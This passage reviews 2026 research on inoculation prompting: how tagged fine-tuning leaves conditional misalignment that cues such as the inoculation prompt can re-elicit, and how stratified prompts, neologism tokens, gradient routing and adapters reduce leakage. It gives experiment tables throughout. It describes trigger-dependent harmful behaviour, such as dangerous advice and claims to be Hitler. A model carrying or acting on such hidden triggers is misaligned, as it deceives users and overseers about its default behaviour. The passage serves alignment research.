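Inoculated models have the same weakness, with the inoculation prompt as the cue. In one test, ordinary fine-tuning led GPT-4.1 to claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of answers when a particular formatting instruction was present. After inoculation, seven of ten models made the claim at most 1% of the time without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Some harmless prompts also brought the behaviour back, including ones with the opposite meaning, though this varied a lot between training runs. When models were trained with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought it back.

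These experiments mostly trained models on answers written by people or other models, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own. One experiment compared the two by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers with an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was present at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had. Two related but harmless prompts had no effect after GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. But using a model's own answers didn't help every model tested.

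A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. Inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across a range of prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the similarity of internal states and 0.67 with the similarity of the texts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51.

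In a second task, where the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, the results correlated even more strongly with similarity of internal states (0.90 and 0.92), but weakly and negatively with similarity of the texts. This suggests that a prompt acts as the tag if the model represents the two similarly, although a correlation can't establish that. Special tokens have the same problem. In O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining experiments, related cues raised misalignment even without the quarantine token.

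### Stratified inoculation prompting

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, supply the missing examples of how to behave without the tag. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, is for data in which most answers show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, so that deleting the bad answers would leave very little. It has five steps:

1. Select a small set of examples that almost certainly don't show the unwanted trait.
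2. Put the inoculation prompt on all the others.
3. Give the clean examples varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait.
4. Repeat the clean examples until they fill a quarter of the training.
5. Deploy the model without any of these prompts.

The clean examples are thus untagged in the relevant sense, although most have some system prompt. A quarter get a general prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" (or, occasionally, none), a quarter get an unrelated statement, a quarter get a request for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and a quarter get an explicit instruction not to follow the inoculation prompt.

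Each training run used about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. In the main experiment, 250 clean examples (5%) appeared five times each, making up 1,250 of the total. The other 3,750 examples showed both traits. The comparison models were trained with ordinary inoculation, with the same 250 clean examples appearing once each and the inoculation prompt on every example.

The experiments covered six pairs of traits, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. All scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over three training runs.

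| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted trait, ordinary inoculation | Wanted trait, stratified | Leakage, ordinary inoculation | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, only clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
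| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The last column shows results for models trained on about 5,000 different clean examples, which a developer in this situation would not have. Stratified inoculation leaked less than ordinary inoculation in all six cases. Some of the remaining leakage was present before any fine-tuning, when the model in the sycophancy test scored 27.8 for sycophancy under a standard prompt and the one in the medical test scored 22.9 for dangerous advice.

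The wanted trait was stronger in five cases, though the difference was clear in only three. The exception was the financial test, where stratified inoculation weakened the wanted trait by about 8 points and still led to far more leakage than fully clean training.

Stratified inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment more than ordinary inoculation did in the three tests with harmful advice. In the financial test, the share of harmful answers to general questions was 76.0% without inoculation, 28.5% with ordinary inoculation and 12.6% with stratified inoculation. The corresponding rates were 33.9%, 11.0% and 2.1% in the sports test, and 59.9%, 29.3% and 10.6% in the medical test.

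### What the prompts and the repetition contribute

The stratified method differs from ordinary inoculation in both the prompts on the clean examples and how often those examples appear. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows average leakage across the six pairs of traits.

| Treatment of the 250 clean examples | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt, used once | 53 |
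| One standard prompt, used once | 43 |
| Varied prompts, used once | 35 |
| Varied prompts, used five times | 22 |

Replacing the inoculation prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" on a twentieth of the data reduced leakage by about 10 points. Varying the prompts had about as large an effect on average, and a much larger one in the test with capitals, where leakage was 31 with the inoculation prompt, 29 with one standard prompt and 10 with varied prompts. A likely reason is that good behaviour can become conditional too, so if the clean examples always have the same prompt, the model may learn to write normally only under that prompt.

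The effect varied across tests. In the poetic-style test, leakage rose from 20 to 30 with one standard prompt and was 24 with varied ones.

When the researchers repeated the clean examples as often as in stratified inoculation but left the inoculation prompt on them, the models leaked less and kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. Changing only the prompts on those examples, as stratified inoculation does, improved both measures further.

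Repeating a few clean examples also worked about as well as collecting more. When clean examples made up a quarter of the training data, using 250 of them five times each led to slightly less leakage than using 1,250 different ones once. Even 50 examples helped when they were repeated to fill half of the training data. But too much repetition can increase leakage, which rose slightly when the 250 examples filled half of the data instead of a quarter.

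A developer could also drop the tagged examples and train only on the 250 clean ones, repeating each about twenty times. Models trained this way leaked less than with stratified inoculation, but they kept less of the wanted trait. In the financial test, 287 of their 600 answers were too garbled to score. So the tagged examples were useful, even though all of them contained bad behaviour.

The clean examples also have to show the default behaviour the developer wants. In a variation of the French and capitals test, 90% of the training answers were tagged and in French capitals. When the other 10% were in French with normal capitalisation, the model scored between 0.61 and 0.69 out of 1 for French by default. When that 10% was ordinary answers that weren't in French, it scored 0.02, the same as before fine-tuning.

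### Missed bad examples and unnecessary tags

A classifier that separates clean examples from bad ones will make mistakes in both directions. The researchers imitated these mistakes by swapping answers while keeping the prompts the same. In some runs they replaced a share of the untagged clean answers with bad ones, and in others they replaced a share of the tagged bad answers with clean ones.

| Share of the group with the wrong kind of answer | Leakage, bad answers left untagged | Leakage, clean answers tagged |
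|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

The percentages understate the contrast because the tagged group was three times as large. A 5% error rate among the clean examples meant about a dozen bad answers, which filled about 60 of the 5,000 training places and raised leakage by 7 points. Tagging clean answers in about 1,875 places lowered leakage slightly.

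The formula for p(x|∅) predicts this asymmetry, because a bad untagged example changes the default directly, while a clean answer under the tag only changes what the model does when the tag is present. Models trained only on untagged bad answers scored about 85 for the unwanted trait under a standard prompt. A model that copied the mixture of its untagged examples would therefore leak about 3, 16 and 32 points more at the three error rates. The actual increases were 7, 21 and 37 points, so the missed examples did somewhat more harm than expected from their share of the untagged data.

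A developer should therefore tag an example when in doubt. This leaves fewer clean untagged examples, but the results on repetition suggest that a few are enough. However, the errors in the experiment were random, and the two groups stayed the same size. A real classifier might consistently miss one subtle kind of bad answer, and the model would then learn from the untagged examples to give that kind of answer by default.

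### Clean answers under the tag

After stratified inoculation, a model still shows the unwanted behaviour when asked for it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones reduced the unwanted behaviour under that prompt roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but a good deal of it remained even at 50%. The model kept the wanted trait.

Developers can also do this after inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further round of training that restores the inoculation prompt and teaches the model to give the same clean answers with it as without it. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) reports that this takes few resources and effectively reduces the remaining misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead mixes in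 examples in which the model reports on itself. These examples reduced misalignment more than ordinary harmless ones did and, when combined with inoculation, limited the spread of misalignment to related prompts.

### Who can supply the label

An inoculation prompt is an ordinary sentence that any user can type. A provider could restrict access by making the tag depend on something only the provider controls. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt in the bad examples, and gave some clean examples the same prompt with a wrong password or none. The unwanted behaviour was then much weaker without the right password, which a provider could delete from users' messages.

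Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use a tag that users cannot type at all. A neologism is a new word, and here it is a token added to the model's vocabulary. The method works as follows:

1. Add the token and train only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training questions use about a thousand pairs of answers, with and without the unwanted trait, and teach the model that the token stands for that trait.
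2. Fine-tune the model with the token as the whole system prompt of the bad examples. Clean examples with varied prompts make up the other half of the training.
3. Delete the token's numbers before deployment.

If a user types the token's name, the program splits it into ordinary tokens, so the model never receives the token that the bad behaviour depends on.

Tests of the method used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The main tasks were harmful advice about sports, money and health, and a set of unpopular tastes. In the informative cases, typing the English inoculation prompt made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after stratified inoculation, and at most 8% after neologism inoculation. For Qwen on the sports task, the rate was 32% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with neologism inoculation. Leakage without any label was about the same for both methods.

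The wanted trait in these tests was adding historical background. Qwen and Gemma kept this trait about as well as they did with stratified inoculation, or better. OLMo added historical background in only 15% to 49% of answers, compared with about 50% with stratified inoculation.

On the sports and money tasks, a model trained with an English label gave misaligned answers 17.9% of the time when someone typed that label. Replacing the label with a new, untypeable token reduced this to 2.0% if the token was untrained and 1.8% if it had been trained beforehand to have a meaning. Training the token mainly lowered leakage, from 0.152 to 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the untrained token was easier to imitate, and some typed prompts could still bring the behaviour back.

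The method hides the bad behaviour without deleting it, and the behaviour returned when the researchers restored the token's numbers. Hiding it can be useful if the developer wants to keep a risky skill for trusted users, but it gives no protection against someone who has both the weights and the token. On Gemma and OLMo, some prompts brought back part of the behaviour without the token. The method failed on two other tasks. Models trained to agree with users' wrong answers still did so without any label, and when a user asked for abuse, models trained on abusive replies were more abusive with this method than with stratified inoculation.

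Gradient routing comes closer to real deletion. It directs what the model learns from flagged examples into separate weights, which the developer then removes. In the comparison by Africa and Holmes, it leaked less than neologism inoculation in 11 of 12 cases on the main tasks, but it lost more of the wanted trait on two of the three models. On the sports task, Gemma gave historical background in 13% of answers after gradient routing, compared with 89% after neologism inoculation.

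In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of removable weights added to a model. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait and freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less towards learning it, as with an inoculation prompt. They keep only the second adapter at deployment.

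Inoculation adapters also work for behaviour that no prompt can produce. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the original model could not use, so instructing it to use the cipher had no effect. Ordinary inoculation failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With inoculation adapters, the models learned to write plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training answers contained no unencoded French.

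The frozen adapter has to contain the right trait. Over nine experiments, an adapter with the right trait suppressed the unwanted trait best, while one with random weights made little difference. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and unwanted behaviour, which looks like conditionalisation again. The right adapter also left fewer unexpected triggers than an inoculation prompt. An automated audit found none that the original model didn't already have, though the researchers call this weak evidence.

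The basic adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter preserved more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more triggers. The averages are uncertain because results differed widely between experiments. On Africa and Holmes's sports task, the basic adapter made two of three models less responsive to the typed inoculation prompt but erased the historical background they were supposed to learn.
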